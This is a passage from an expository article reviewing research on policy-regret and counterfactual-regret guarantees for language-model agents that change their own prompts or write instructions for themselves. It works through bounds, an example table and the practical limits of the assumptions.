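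They split the agent's excess loss over this comparator into three parts:

- **Selection.** How much worse the chosen configurations are than the best available one, each judged on the history it would have produced by itself.
- **Restriction.** How much is lost because the selector may choose only from part of the configurations, such as those that change the prompt but not the parameters.
- **State.** How much the agent's actual, mixed history helped or harmed it.

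Policy regret within the available configurations is the sum of selection and state. To bound it, Kim and colleagues use the shrinking dartboard, the version of Hedge that rarely switches. They assume that a choice stops affecting losses after $m$ further tasks, and that after each task the selector learns what every configuration would have lost on its own history. The policy regret with $K$ configurations is then at most

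$$2\sqrt{\ln K\,\bigl(T/8+m(T-1)\bigr)}.$$

They also give bounds for weaker feedback. This table evaluates all three for 24 configurations, 1,000 tasks and $m=4$.

| What the selector learns after each task | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|
| The loss of every configuration on its own history | 229 |
| The loss of one randomly chosen configuration on its own history | 451 |
| Only the loss that occurred | More than 1,000 |

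A bound above 1,000 is useless because the total loss can't exceed 1,000. With only the losses that occurred, the bound takes about 340,000 tasks to fall to 0.23 per task, the value in the first row.

A benchmark can satisfy these assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on translating questions into database queries. They could run every configuration on every question, and in a version with dialogues, a reset after each dialogue limited how long a choice could matter. A real workspace has no such reset. A flaw in the code from the third task may cause a failure in the nine-hundredth, and a log of 500 tasks wouldn't rule that out. Kim and colleagues warn that clearing a cache isn't enough, because the effects may persist elsewhere in the system. It is also impossible to rerun an interaction with a human user to see how they would have reacted to another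 configuration.

The tests also show that a selector can have low policy regret and still perform poorly if its options are bad. In the version without dialogues, a selector restricted to 6 prompts had lower regret within its own options than one with all 24 configurations, but it produced more failures because its options were worse. In simulations, switching less often reduced losses when mixed histories were harmful and increased losses when mixed histories were helpful.

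*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that also write new instructions for themselves. Their comparators are complete procedures for writing, testing and using instructions within a fixed budget. A comparator can't use an instruction merely because the learner wrote it. The theorem adds up bounds on every way the agent may fall behind, including useful instructions it never writes and differences between the real agent and an idealized algorithm. Regret per task tends to zero if this sum grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

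Some of the conditions are very hard to check. One requires each attempt to write a useful instruction to succeed with at least some probability $\rho$, whatever attempts have failed before. With $\rho=0.1$, the chance that 44 attempts all fail is at most 1 percent. Now suppose the agent succeeds on its first attempt at a tenth of its problems and never succeeds on the others. Its success rate on first attempts is also 10 percent, but any problem it fails once it will always fail, so the chance of 44 failures is 90 percent. We can't tell these two cases apart from first attempts alone.

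Another condition limits how much the distribution of the real agent's next state, including its entire memory, may differ from that of the idealized algorithm. Without further assumptions about how errors spread, a difference of 0.0001 per step can add 0.1 to the loss per task over 1,000 tasks. Nobody could measure such small differences for every possible state of an agent's memory.

Li and colleagues verified all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the conditions, but they state that the conditions must be shown to hold in each application. They show this for an agent they built for the purpose, which repairs its behaviour with templates it has verified. Over 10,100 tasks, its regret is at most 270, or about 0.027 per task. The comparison includes only two procedures, one that makes the repair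 immediately and one that never reflects.
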